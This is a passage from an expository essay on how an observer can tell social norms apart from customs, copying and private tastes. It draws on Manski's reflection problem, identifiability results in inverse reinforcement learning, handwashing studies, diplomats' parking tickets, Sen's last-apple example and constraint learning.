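The model treats diners as interchangeable, which real diners are not. A record that followed individuals might show that one woman returns her tray every day and the man beside her hardly ever does. This record would be more detailed, but it still wouldn't explain why each of them behaves that way. They may differ in how much they dislike mess, how much they care about other people's views, or what they believe those views to be.

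### The reflection problem

An observer who studies only one canteen sees only one pair of expectations, so it seems natural to compare canteens. Suppose she visits a hundred and finds that people return their trays more often where others do too. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, the working paper behind his 1993 article, Manski (1991) showed why this pattern may not be evidence that diners influence one another.

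Manski defines an *endogenous social effect* as one in which a person's tendency to behave in some way varies with how common that behaviour is in her reference group. He notes that writers call such effects social norms, peer influences, conformity, imitation and herd behaviour, among other names. An observer who established an endogenous effect would have ruled out a pure custom, but still wouldn't know whether people were copying one another or following a norm. The reflection problem may prevent her from establishing an endogenous effect at all.

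To see why, suppose that older diners return their trays more often. Let *y* be the share of days on which a particular diner returns hers, and *z* her age. Capital letters stand for facts about her canteen: *Y* is its average return rate, *Z* the average age of its diners, and *W* the convenience of its rack. A simple model adds up the influences:

y = α + β·Y + γ·Z + δ·W + η·z + u

Here β is the endogenous effect, and the coefficient γ measures a *contextual effect*, the effect of sitting among older people whatever they do with their trays. The effect of the shared surroundings is δ, and the effect of the diner's own age is η. The term *u* covers everything else and averages zero in every canteen.

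The model must also hold on average. If we average both sides over all the diners in a canteen, *y* becomes *Y*, *z* becomes *Z*, and *u* disappears:

Y = α + β·Y + (γ + η)·Z + δ·W

Provided that β is not 1, we can solve for the average return rate:

Y = [α + (γ + η)·Z + δ·W] / (1 − β)

The return rate that was supposed to explain each diner's conduct is thus an exact function of average age and the convenience of the rack. An observer who already knows *Z* and *W* learns nothing more from *Y*. Putting the solution back into the original equation gives

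y = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)]·Z + [δ/(1 − β)]·W + η·z + u

Unlimited data can reveal the four coefficients in this last equation, as long as *Z*, *W* and *z* vary separately enough. But the model has five unknowns. One of the coefficients is η, the effect of a diner's own age. The other four unknowns appear only in the three combinations α/(1 − β), (γ + βη)/(1 − β) and δ/(1 − β), which many different sets of values can produce.

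Suppose that each extra decade of a diner's own age adds 5 percentage points to her return rate, and each extra decade in the canteen's average age adds another 5. β may be one half and γ zero, in which case diners respond strongly to what others do with their trays. Or β may be zero and γ 0.05, in which case diners return their trays more often in older company but ignore what others do with theirs. If α and δ are twice as large in the second case, both versions fit the records of all hundred canteens perfectly.

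A researcher can get a definite answer by assuming that one of the two effects is absent. Ruling out contextual effects gives a β of one half, while ruling out endogenous effects gives a γ of 0.05. Researchers have often chosen between these assumptions according to which effect they wanted to study. Without either assumption, the data still support a weaker conclusion. If average age predicts tidiness after the observer has allowed for each diner's own age, then β and γ cannot both be zero, so diners affect one another in some way. This conclusion holds only if *u* contains no other reason for average age to predict tidiness. If tidy people of all ages prefer to eat where the company is older, average age will predict tidiness even if diners have no influence on one another.

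Manski shows that the problem can remain in a simpler model without contextual effects or shared surroundings. If every canteen has the same mix of ages, the model predicts the same return rate everywhere, so there is no variation in that rate whose effect one could measure. If each canteen serves a single age group, one cannot separate a diner's age from her companions'. Identification is possible only between these extremes, where group composition is moderately related to the characteristic that affects conduct.

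All of this assumes that the observer knows whose behaviour matters to whom. Manski considers a researcher who does not, and who studies school achievement using records of each student's ability and ethnicity. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, and that ability is the only other influence, the data will be consistent with students matching the average of their group. If the researcher assumes instead that students compare themselves with everyone of their own ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity both affect achievement directly, the same data will be consistent with no group influence. An observer cannot tell from records of behaviour which grouping is right. The canteen's observer has the same difficulty if diners care only about their own colleagues and she doesn't know who works with whom.

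Manski takes no position on whether social effects are real or large. He thinks the problem helps explain why economists and sociologists have disagreed about them for so long. Many economists regard supposed social effects as the sum of individual processes, while most sociologists regard them as fundamental. The available data do not rule out either view.

### Ways round the reflection problem, and what they cost

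The problem arises from a particular model, so a different model may avoid it. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that it arises only when people respond to a single group. If diners also respond to people in other groups, such as those from the office next door, identification becomes possible. A time lag can help too. If today's diners respond to yesterday's return rate, today's average no longer has to match the average that influenced them. The observer then has to know which groups matter or how long influence takes, and a tally of trays doesn't include that information.

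The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf gave a more general reply. The linear model adds up influences in a straight line, but returning a tray is a yes-or-no choice, and a return rate has to level off as it approaches 0 or 100 per cent. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* therefore uses logistic models, the family to which the canteen formula belongs, and adds a desire to conform. In such a model, the return rate is a curved function of average age, while the contextual effect of age on the log-odds is linear. This difference lets an observer with enough varied canteens separate the effect of the return rate from the contextual effect of age.

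If the desire to conform is strong enough, these models can also have several equilibria, which are average return rates that people would produce if they expected them. In the canteen formula without its norm term, this can happen only if *J* is greater than 4. With *J* at 6 and *b* at −3.2, the equilibria are return rates of about 5, 60 and 90 per cent, although the middle one is unstable and a small disturbance would move the rate up or down. Two canteens with identical diners could therefore have very different return rates. An observer who saw such a pair might suspect social influence, but she would first have to rule out a hidden difference between the canteens.

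This solution works only if the observer knows the shape of the curve, because the information comes from its bend. If she assumes the wrong shape, she can be confident in a wrong answer. She must also assume that the canteens do not differ in unmeasured ways connected with who eats there, and that diners' expectations match the actual return rates. She still cannot distinguish the explanations from a single canteen with a steady return rate of 90 per cent, because a single point has no bend.

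Even an ideal set of canteens might not separate copying from a social norm. Suppose that wherever more people return their trays, equally many more think one ought to, so that *n* always equals *m*. The norm term is then L·m², while the copying term is still J·m. The observer could in principle tell the curve from the straight line, but only because the invented formula happens to multiply the two expectations. If the norm's effect depended on *n* alone, its term would be L·m, and no number of canteens would distinguish it from copying.

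### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they infer what an agent wants from what it does. They represent these wants as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and may take the result into account. Unlimited observation would reveal the agent's *policy*, the probability of each action in each situation, but different reward functions can lead to the same policy.

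*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting ambiguity with an *invariance partition*, which groups reward functions that generate the same data. If *f* is the process that turns a reward function into observable data, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same cell of the partition when f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, an observer can identify the right cell but cannot pick out one reward function inside it.

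Skalse and colleagues write about rewards in general, but their idea extends easily to norms. Suppose a diner can return her tray or leave it, and her log-odds of returning it equal the reward for returning minus the reward for leaving. The norm follower in the table prefers leaving by 1.85, but she believes in a rule that trays should be returned, and breaking it lowers her reward by 4.05, so leaving is worse overall by 2.2. A diner who has never heard of the rule and simply prefers returning by 2.2 will behave the same way.

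The same substitution works for any rule with a fixed penalty. Suppose an agent has a reward function *r* and follows a rule with penalty *c* for breaking it. A second agent has no rule, but its reward function *r′* equals *r* − *c* for actions that break the first agent's rule and *r* for all others. The two agents will make the same choices. The substitution also works in reverse, so any taste can be redescribed as a different taste plus a rule. An observer cannot even tell from the record whether a rule requires an action or forbids it. A diner who prefers returning her tray by 5, but believes in a rule against it with a penalty of 2.8, also has log-odds of 2.2.

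The equivalence holds even for a rule that applies only in some situations. If the rule applies only when other diners are present, the new reward function can make leaving a tray unpleasant only in company. An observer can exclude such a reward function by limiting what a taste may depend on, for instance by assuming that nobody's dislike of mess varies with the number of onlookers. That assumption may be sensible, but it comes from the observer's view of human nature, not from the record. Bicchieri's formula, which subtracts a penalty for breaking a norm from a material payoff, needs a similar assumption, because it separates the norm from the payoff only if the observer already knows what the payoff is worth to the player. The norm-augmented Markov games that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use also separate rules from individual rewards by construction.

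For longer chains of action, Skalse and colleagues determine the whole cell, meaning every reward function that produces the same policy, for an agent that chooses noisily, taking better actions more often than worse ones. Two kinds of change to the reward function keep the policy the same. *Potential shaping* adds reward at one point in a chain of actions and takes it back later. For example, a diner who likes to see her tray on the rack may act just like one who likes it equally but also enjoys picking the tray up, then loses that extra enjoyment at the end of the trip, however the trip ends. The other change moves reward among the possible results of a single action without changing the average.

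The same behaviour can hide a difference in motive that matters for norms. Suppose that one in ten diners who leave a tray is scolded. One woman feels guilty whenever she leaves hers, which lowers her reward by 1 unit. Another never feels guilty but hates being scolded, which lowers her reward by 10. Each loses 1 unit on average by leaving a tray, so if they are otherwise alike, they will leave their trays equally often. In Bicchieri's terms, the first woman accepts that the other diners are entitled to expect a clear table, while the second complies only because of possible sanctions.

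Some of the ambiguity about rewards is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes *representational* from *experimental* unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability arises because different reward functions can represent the same wants, just as dollars and cents can express the same price. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A constant reward function, which describes an agent that wants nothing in particular, is compatible with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. This holds for the perfect optimisers that Amin and Singh study, but a noisy chooser without preferences would leave half of her trays behind.

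Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions differ but lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to remove this ambiguity. Their result suggests that observing an agent in varied environments helps more than collecting more observations in the same one. But it assumes that the agent acts optimally and keeps the same rewards throughout, and that the learner designs each environment, which a passive observer cannot do.

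### Preferences and ways of deciding

These results assume that the observer knows how people turn their wants into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in 2018. They proved that when a learner tries to infer both an agent's rewards and its way of deciding from a single stream of behaviour, degenerate solutions always remain, even if the learner favours the combination that is simplest overall.

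The diner in the canteen returns her tray 90 per cent of the time. Let *d* be the difference in reward between returning the tray and leaving it, and let *h* measure how reliably she acts on her wants, so that her log-odds of returning it are *h* times *d*. Her return rate fixes only this product, at 2.2. She may have a moderate preference for returning the tray and act on it fairly reliably (*h* = 1, *d* = 2.2). She may care twice as much and be half as reliable (*h* = 0.5, *d* = 4.4). Or she may want to leave the tray and systematically act against her wishes (*h* = −1, *d* = −2.2). Hardly anyone would believe this last description, but it is no more complicated than the first, and we reject it because of what we already know about people.

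Following a norm may be a way of deciding what to do. According to *The Rules We Live By*, people sometimes weigh the consequences of their actions, but they often take what Bicchieri calls the heuristic route instead. They recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and apply a default rule from memory. A diner who automatically carries her tray to the rack in any self-service restaurant might be following a norm or just a habit. On an ordinary day nothing challenges the expectations behind a norm, so neither she nor an observer may have a chance to find out which it is.

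How people weigh the future adds to the difficulty. Most of this research assumes *exponential discounting*, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay. Psychological evidence favours *hyperbolic discounting*, which can make people change their minds as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives.

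Before the agent buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. An agent who doesn't foresee this will buy the membership and never exercise, and it is then unclear which choice shows what the agent wants. Skalse and Abate prove that when agents discount in this or any other non-exponential way, their behaviour does not in general reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy, whereas the behaviour of exponential discounters does if their environment stays the same.

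### Prediction without a unique explanation

An observer who cannot identify a single explanation can still rule some out. The canteen's 90 per cent return rate is inconsistent with most combinations of taste, copying and norm. For instance, diners who didn't mind mess and took no notice of one another would return only half of their trays. Outside knowledge can exclude more combinations. If a reliable source told the observer that these diners' private taste was −1.4, she could reject a pure custom and would know that copying and the norm together added 3.6 to the log-odds, but not how much each contributed.

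For some purposes the remaining ambiguity makes no difference. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity is harmless for a task if any two reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same answer to the task. A manager deciding how many cleaners to employ next Tuesday needs only the return rate, which is 90 per cent under every explanation that fits the record. Ambiguity is often harmless for imitation too, since, as Skalse and Abate point out, a system can learn to copy someone's behaviour without getting that person's intentions right. Understanding the person does require getting them right.

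The manager's forecast depends on conditions staying the same. If the diner who did all the scolding retires, the guilty woman still loses 1 unit by leaving a tray, but the other woman now loses nothing, so a forecast that was correct for both becomes wrong for her. Skalse and colleagues go further and prove that when the likely results of an action change, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can assign the action any average value in the new one. The proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after the action, as the fear of a scolding does.

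It can also be hard to know whether conditions have stayed the same. The manager can see that the rack hasn't moved and that the usual people have come to lunch. But if a social norm keeps the tables clear, the relevant conditions include what the diners believe about one another. Those beliefs can weaken without any visible change in the canteen, and the manager may find out only when the trays start to pile up.

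## Which changes in circumstances separate the explanations

A passive observer learns most when something changes, because diners who return their trays for different reasons may then respond differently. The canteen's observer has to wait for such changes, unlike the learner that Amin and Singh studied. Five changes can help her: other people start to act differently, onlookers come or go, people move between groups, the options change, or people go out of their way to avoid a situation.

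### Other people's conduct

In the canteen model, all three explanations gave a return rate of 90 per cent when diners expected 90 per cent of the others to return their trays (*m*) and 90 per cent to think one ought to (*n*). The table shows what happens to that rate when one expectation falls and the other stays at 0.9.

| Explanation | Before the change | *m* falls to 0.5 | *n* falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
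| Custom | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Descriptive norm | 90% | 65% | 90% |
| Social norm | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Suppose a nearby conference fills the canteen with visitors who leave their trays on the tables, so the regulars now expect only half of all diners to return theirs. If the regulars start leaving trays too, they are not following a pure custom, but they may be copying or following a norm.

The gap between 65 and 60 per cent does not help, because it depends on the numbers chosen for the example. A norm follower with a private taste of −1.4 and a norm weight *L* of 4.44 has log-odds of −1.4 + 4.44 × 0.9 × *m*, which is −1.4 + 4*m*, the same as the copier's formula. While *n* stays at 0.9, the observer could therefore watch *m* take every value from 0 to 1 without learning whether the diners were copying one another or following a norm.

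A fall in *n* would separate the explanations sharply, but nobody can see *n* directly, since it is a belief about other people's beliefs. The observer sees only whether diners return their trays. If returns drop to 20 per cent on an otherwise ordinary day, the diners may have stopped believing that others care. But diners who follow a custom would also return 20 per cent if their taste for it fell by 3.6, perhaps because the management had moved the rack upstairs. Even if the observer confirms that the rack is in its usual place, she cannot check whether people have grown tired of the walk.

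She doesn't see *m* either. She sees how many diners return their trays, and has to assume that the others notice. The regulars may also take the abandoned trays as a sign that fewer people care. If *n* then falls to 0.5 along with *m*, the norm followers' rate drops to 35 per cent instead of 60.

How often the observer counts also matters. Suppose the visitors come only once, and the regulars then expect each day's return rate to match the previous day's. Over the next three days, the copiers return 65, 77 and 84 per cent of trays, and the norm followers 60, 70 and 79 per cent. Both rates are rising back towards 90 per cent, so an observer who counts trays once a month would probably miss the episode.

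*Another Look at Hand-Washing Behavior* (Monk-Turner, Edwards and colleagues, 2005) cites a 2003 study by Lankford and others, which found that hospital workers were significantly less likely to wash their hands when a higher-ranking person did not. This counts against hand-washing being a pure custom, unless something such as an emergency made everyone hurry. But a junior nurse might be copying the senior doctor, or might conclude from the doctor's conduct that nobody there insists on washing.

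A change in people's private reasons can be just as ambiguous. In 2003, during Toronto's outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, observers found that 95 per cent of men and 97 per cent of women washed their hands in the city's airport washrooms. Across all six cities in the survey, the figures were 74 and 83 per cent. People in Toronto had more reason to protect themselves, but they also had more reason to expect others to wash and to disapprove of anyone who didn't.

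### Handwashing with and without company

Handwashing is convenient for studying the effect of onlookers because people do it many times a day, sometimes alone and sometimes in company. Over three weeks in October 2004, Monk-Turner and colleagues recorded what 410 people did after flushing the toilet in a university's public restrooms. They classed people as observed if they were in full view of another user or the researcher. For the rest, the researcher watched from inside a stall with the door slightly ajar.

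Of the 210 people with someone in view, 79 per cent washed their hands, compared with 73 per cent of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but with samples of this size the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 14-point rise when someone was in view, so a moderate effect remains possible. The researcher was sometimes the onlooker, so the study was not purely passive.

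Other researchers have found larger differences. In *The effects of social norms on male hygiene* (Nalbone, Lee and colleagues, 2005), 90 per cent of men washed their hands when someone else was present and 44 per cent when alone, but the sample included only 93 men. For *Video Surveillance Captures Student Hand Hygiene Behavior*, Pickering, Blum and colleagues (2014) filmed the hand-cleaning stations beside the latrines of four primary schools in Nairobi. Students cleaned their hands after 71 per cent of visits when at least one other student was there, and after 48 per cent when alone.

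Much of that gap may have come from differences between schools. After adjustment, the rate in company was only 14 per cent higher than the rate alone. Students cleaned their hands after 82 per cent of visits at the two schools with hand sanitizer dispensers, and after 44 per cent at the two with soap and water. If the sanitizer stations were also busier, the unadjusted comparison would have made company look more influential than it was. Even within one school, a child who goes alone during a lesson may be in more of a hurry than one who goes with friends at break.

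Another difficulty is that staff had told the students about the cameras, so a child alone at the tap may still have felt watched. At the soap schools, observers near the latrines recorded a rate of 45 per cent on days when the cameras ran and 36 per cent on other days. One teacher said that when the camera was there, "we made sure there was water in the tank". At least part of the increase may therefore have come from what the adults did rather than from children caring more about being seen. At the sanitizer schools, which didn't need water, the cameras made no measurable difference.

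An observer can have a much larger effect, even without asking questions. Pickering and colleagues cite an American intensive care unit where video showed staff cleaning their hands less than 10 per cent of the time. Observers standing in the same place had recorded 60 per cent.

When people do wash their hands less in private, they evidently don't wash only to have clean hands. Around others, they may copy the person at the next sink, fear a disapproving look, or want to make a good impression. Another person's presence may also remind them of the norm, as the psychologist Robert Wicklund suggested in 1975. Such a reminder could work on someone who personally believes in washing and doesn't care what others think.

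Behaviour that stays the same when nobody is watching is even harder to interpret. People who comply out of fear or a wish to please lose their motive when nobody will find out. But a person who accepts other people's expectations as reasonable still has to justify a breach to herself, so she may wash her hands in an empty restroom just like someone who hates dirt. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri argues that where people are anonymous and face no sanctions, a norm can survive only if enough people comply for this reason. Comparing public and private behaviour is therefore likely to miss the norms that people accept most fully.

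### Diplomats in New York

People who move abroad leave many of their old surroundings behind but keep the habits and beliefs they grew up with. If newcomers from different countries then behave differently in the same place, local conditions alone cannot explain the difference. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) applied this idea to the parking tickets of diplomats at the United Nations in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore their fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

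Fisman and Miguel compared unpaid parking tickets at the missions of 149 countries with an index of corruption in each country, based mainly on surveys of experts and investors. Norway's 12 diplomats had no unpaid tickets, while Nigeria's 25 averaged 59 each per year. The statistical model predicted about 80 per cent fewer violations for a country with Norway's corruption score than for an otherwise similar country with Nigeria's. The relationship was no weaker after adjusting for national income, which could have mattered because richer countries might have bought more parking spaces. It also held for tickets issued at night and well away from the UN, when the diplomats were probably not working.

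There were exceptions. Kuwait's diplomats had the most unpaid tickets, 249 each per year, although the country scored better than average on corruption. Colombia scored worse than average, but its 16 diplomats had no unpaid tickets.

In autumn 2002 the city began to take diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98 per cent. The diplomats had evidently been able to park legally, so a shortage of spaces cannot have been the main reason for the earlier violations. Under enforcement, diplomats from more corrupt countries still had more unpaid tickets, but the totals were tiny.

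It is less clear whether the study isolates norms. Fisman and Miguel interpret the differences before 2002 as the effect of "cultural or social norms" from home, but diplomats may also bring their tastes with them. A Norwegian diplomat may have grown up with a dislike of blocking other people's driveways, and may keep it wherever she lives. In Bicchieri's terms, this would be a shared preference or a personal normative belief. Fisman and Miguel do not try to separate these possibilities, and they write that a shift in "norms (or tastes)" might change diplomats' conduct permanently.

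The fact that some diplomats park legally is a little hard to explain by social norms in Bicchieri's sense. A conditional follower should be tempted to give up the norm when she sees other diplomats parking wherever they like. If she still parks legally, either her commitment doesn't depend on what others do, or the people who matter to her are elsewhere, such as in her own mission or at home. Ticket records don't show whose opinion she cares about.

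Diplomats may also have feared punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, mostly about the problem in general. Diplomats who broke the rules early in their posting did not leave sooner than others. A former city official recalled that missions rarely punished anyone for parking tickets. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that none of this is conclusive, since some diplomats may have parked legally to avoid such punishment.

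A diplomat with fixed tastes in a fixed setting should behave the same way throughout a posting, but parking violations rose the longer diplomats stayed. Fisman and Miguel put the increase at 8.4 per cent a month, although their regression uses the logarithm of months, which implies about 6 per cent for each doubling of the stay. The proportional rise was largest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who had started from a much lower level. Their sense of what other diplomats did may have changed, or they may equally have wanted to park illegally all along and only gradually learned that nothing would happen if they did. The difference between countries in this trend was also no longer statistically significant in a model that allowed for each diplomat's own average.

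Alvarez-Franco and Restrepo-Tobón (2019), in *Law abiding diplomats*, found a similar pattern in Washington, D.C. Missions from countries where people generally respect the law had fewer unpaid tickets. They doubt that an unpaid ticket is an act of corruption, because the embassy owes the fine and the diplomat may gain nothing personally. They prefer to see it as a sign of disregard for rules. The tickets can hardly show which explanation is right, because the paper's measures of corruption and of the rule of law have a correlation of 0.94. Any other national trait that varies in the same way could also explain the pattern. Jones and Nye (2011), for instance, attributed the New York pattern to differences in schooling and in average IQ scores.

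### The last apple

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a polite dinner guest who takes an apple when the fruit basket holds two but not when it holds one. Economists usually assume that a person's choices reflect a stable ranking of the options, but no fixed ranking explains both of hers. Taking an apple suggests that she prefers it to nothing, and declining one suggests the reverse. The obvious explanation is that she likes apples but follows a rule against taking the last one.

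Bossert and Suzumura (2008) make this explanation precise in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each with a menu and an option the norm forbids on that menu. The rule about apples has one pair, the menu {nothing, apple} and the forbidden option of taking the apple. A person's choices are rational given a norm if there is a single ranking under which her choice from each menu is the best option the norm allows. The guest's choices pass this test if she ranks an apple above nothing.

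The test can also fail. Suppose the guest took an apple from a basket of two but nothing from a basket of three, where the rule does not apply. Her first choice shows that she likes taking that apple at least as much as taking nothing, and her second shows that she likes taking nothing at least as much as taking any of the three apples. If her ranking is consistent, the apple she took earlier must be among her best options in the larger basket, yet she leaves it. A liking for apples and a rule about the last one would not explain this.

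However, Bossert and Suzumura take the norm as given, while an observer has to discover it. Their definition allows any list of forbidden choices that leaves at least one option open on each menu. If the observer can choose the list freely, she can explain any behaviour by supposing that the norm forbids everything the person didn't choose and that the person is indifferent between all options.

Even Sen's two choices fit an opposite explanation. Perhaps the guest dislikes apples, but a norm forbids her to refuse fruit when the host has plenty. She then declines a single apple because she dislikes apples, and takes one of two because the norm requires it. To choose between the explanations, the observer would have to know whether she likes apples, or see her choose where neither norm could apply.

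In *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, Yamamori (2013) works out which patterns of choice fit exactly one norm. For example, suppose a guest is indifferent between taking either apple and taking nothing when there are two apples, but always declines the last one. Given her indifference when there are two, only a ban on taking the last apple explains why she never takes it. But the norm that forbids everything she didn't choose always fits, so if only one norm fits a record, it must be that one.

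All of this assumes that an apple means the same thing to her on both menus. Sen's other example shows why it might not. A person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would rather stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. This need not involve a norm, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the acquaintance that changes the prospect of having tea there. Similarly, a guest might leave the last apple because she wonders why everyone else has rejected it. Or she might dislike taking an apple when that leaves none for others, which would be a preference about the whole basket.

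Consistent choices do not rule out a norm either. According to Baigent's *Choice, norms and revealed preference*, choices shaped by a norm can, but need not, look as if the person is simply following a preference. If the basket always held two apples, an observer would never see the guest politely decline the last one.

### Keeping clear of a norm

People sometimes reveal a norm by avoiding situations where it applies. Turnbull described the Ik as hunting alone to avoid having to share food, and mending their roofs at night to avoid having to repay help.

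Avoidance is useful evidence when it takes extra effort and brings no other obvious benefit. Repairing a roof is harder in the dark, and a person who just liked working alone could work by day and turn down help. Working at night makes more sense if he expected neighbours to offer help and knew that accepting or refusing it would have consequences. Solitary hunting is weaker evidence, because a hunter in a famine might also hide his catch for fear of theft.

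The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked among the Ik in the 1980s, disputed much of Turnbull's account. In 2020 the anthropologist Cathryn Townsend and colleagues reported that Ik culture encourages sharing with those in need, and that the Ik gave about as much as people elsewhere in the *dictator game*, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. In their view, the selfishness Turnbull saw may have been real, but he arrived during a severe famine, and people shared again once they had enough. This fits Bicchieri's claim that a norm can persist while people avoid it. It also shows how easily an observer who sees only one period can mistake a response to hunger for a lasting feature of a culture.

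In an experiment by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006), each participant had $10 to divide with a stranger in a dictator game, but could instead leave with $9, and the stranger would never learn of the game. About a third left. Someone who cared only about money would have stayed to keep all $10, and someone who wanted the stranger to have money would have stayed to give some. The people who left apparently wanted to keep the money without disappointing anyone who expected a share.

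The experimenters also ran a version in which the stranger would not learn of the game even if the participant stayed, and hardly anyone paid to leave. This suggests that those who paid in the original version did so because of what the stranger would otherwise believe. It doesn't establish a social norm, since a person might pay to avoid looking greedy even where no rule requires sharing.

Similarly, a canteen observer might look for a diner who pays extra for a takeaway box, and so has no tray to return, even though she plans to eat in the canteen. She probably doesn't enjoy returning trays, but she doesn't feel free to leave one on the table either. The observer would have to see where she eats, because she may just want to finish her lunch at her desk.

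### Different goals, one constraint

Computer scientists have developed a related way of finding rules in behaviour. If people with different goals all pass up the same shortcut, they may share a *constraint*, a limit on what they will do to reach those goals. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, compared safe demonstrations with ways of doing the same task that take less effort. Their method treats the easier ways as unsafe because the demonstrators could have used them but did not.

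Kim, Swamy and colleagues extended the idea to more complex problems in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). Their example is a household robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. The method is given the reward for each task and demonstrations by an expert. It repeatedly finds the behaviour that would get the highest reward under the current estimate of the constraint, then revises the estimate to forbid whatever best distinguishes that behaviour from the expert's.

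A learner that observes only one task can easily infer too many prohibitions. Someone who only makes toast may never open the fridge, so the learner might conclude that opening it is forbidden. Watching a second person open the fridge to make a salad corrects that mistake, but neither person smashes plates, even to save time. Observing people with different goals thus helps to separate what they have no reason to do from what they avoid despite having a reason.

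Identifying the constraint exactly takes far more than two people. Kim and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the learner can recover the constraint up to its scale if it has as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action. A kitchen with 100 situations and five actions in each would require 500 policies. In each case, the expert must also have been able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim instead for behaviour as safe and successful as the expert's.

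Some later work still assumes that the learner knows the reward, including *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which adopts the earlier method. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops that assumption. Its method takes unlabelled records of people with different preferences, such as cautious and aggressive drivers. It sorts the records into groups, estimates what each group wants, and searches for limits that all the groups respect.

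A shared dislike, such as hating the sound of breaking plates, would lower the reward in the same way as a constraint and so produce the same evidence. If all drivers avoid a street, they may be obeying a sign or they may dislike its potholes. The 2026 method does not aim to separate even physical limits from legal ones, and includes both in its constraints. The difference may not matter for planning a safe route.

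Higher stakes could sometimes help distinguish a norm from a preference. A driver who dislikes a street will use it if the detour becomes long enough, while a driver who treats it as off limits whatever the detour will not. This separates an absolute rule from an ordinary taste, but most social norms are not absolute. In Bicchieri's formula, a person breaks a norm when the gain outweighs the penalty she attaches to breaking it, so a driver who avoids the street because of a norm will also use it if the detour becomes long enough.

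The content of the inferred rule can also be misleading. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods of this kind recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures. For a car heading towards a wall, these include every position from which it can no longer stop in time. An observer might therefore infer a rule to stay 20 metres from the wall when the only rule is not to hit it, and would infer a shorter distance from a car with better brakes.

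### The five changes compared

The table gives the most informative result each kind of change can produce and the assumption the observer needs to draw a conclusion from that result.

| Change | Informative result | Counts against | Still possible | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people act differently | A person's conduct follows theirs | A pure custom | Copying, or a social norm | People noticed the change, and nothing else altered their conduct |
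| Onlookers come and go | People comply less when alone | An act done only for its direct results | Copying, hope of approval, fear of reproach, or a personal belief that needs a reminder | People are otherwise in the same position alone and in company |
| People move between groups | Newcomers from different places act differently under the same conditions | Local conditions as the whole explanation | Tastes, personal beliefs, or norms from home | The newcomers face the same costs and opportunities |
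| The options change | A choice between the same two things reverses | A fixed ranking of those things | A norm, a personal rule, or a menu that conveys information | The things mean the same on both menus |
| People avoid the situation | They accept a cost to stay out of it | Enjoyment of the act, or indifference to what others expect | A social norm, or a wish not to look bad | Avoidance brings no other benefit |

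## What sanctions show and what they leave open

A count of trays shows only what diners do. If someone shouts at a man who left his tray behind, the observer also learns that at least one person minds. Some researchers therefore define norms by their enforcement, since it often happens in public.

### Norms as shared classifications

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe social norms as a community's evaluations of behaviour as good or bad. An evaluation belongs to the community if people expect any representative member to share it. They call it a normative social order when conduct systematically follows such evaluations. They don't specify the kind of enforcement, which may be disapproval, a refusal to trade, retaliation or official force. *NormGym* narrows this definition to a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible,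 backed by observable sanctions. By this definition, a rule against entering a room is a norm but a locked door is not, though both may keep people out.

Hadfield and Weingast use a model of two buyers and a seller to explain why the classification has to be shared. The seller sometimes gets a chance to cut costs at a buyer's expense, and each buyer has a private view of which shortcuts count as cheating. Losing one buyer's trade for a period is not enough to deter the seller, but losing both buyers' trade is. To boycott at the same time, the buyers must go by a common standard, even where it differs from their own views. A buyer will give up trade over a wrong done to the other if the standard protects her own interests often enough. The model is a theory of law because an institution announces the standard, whereas no institution announces informal norms.

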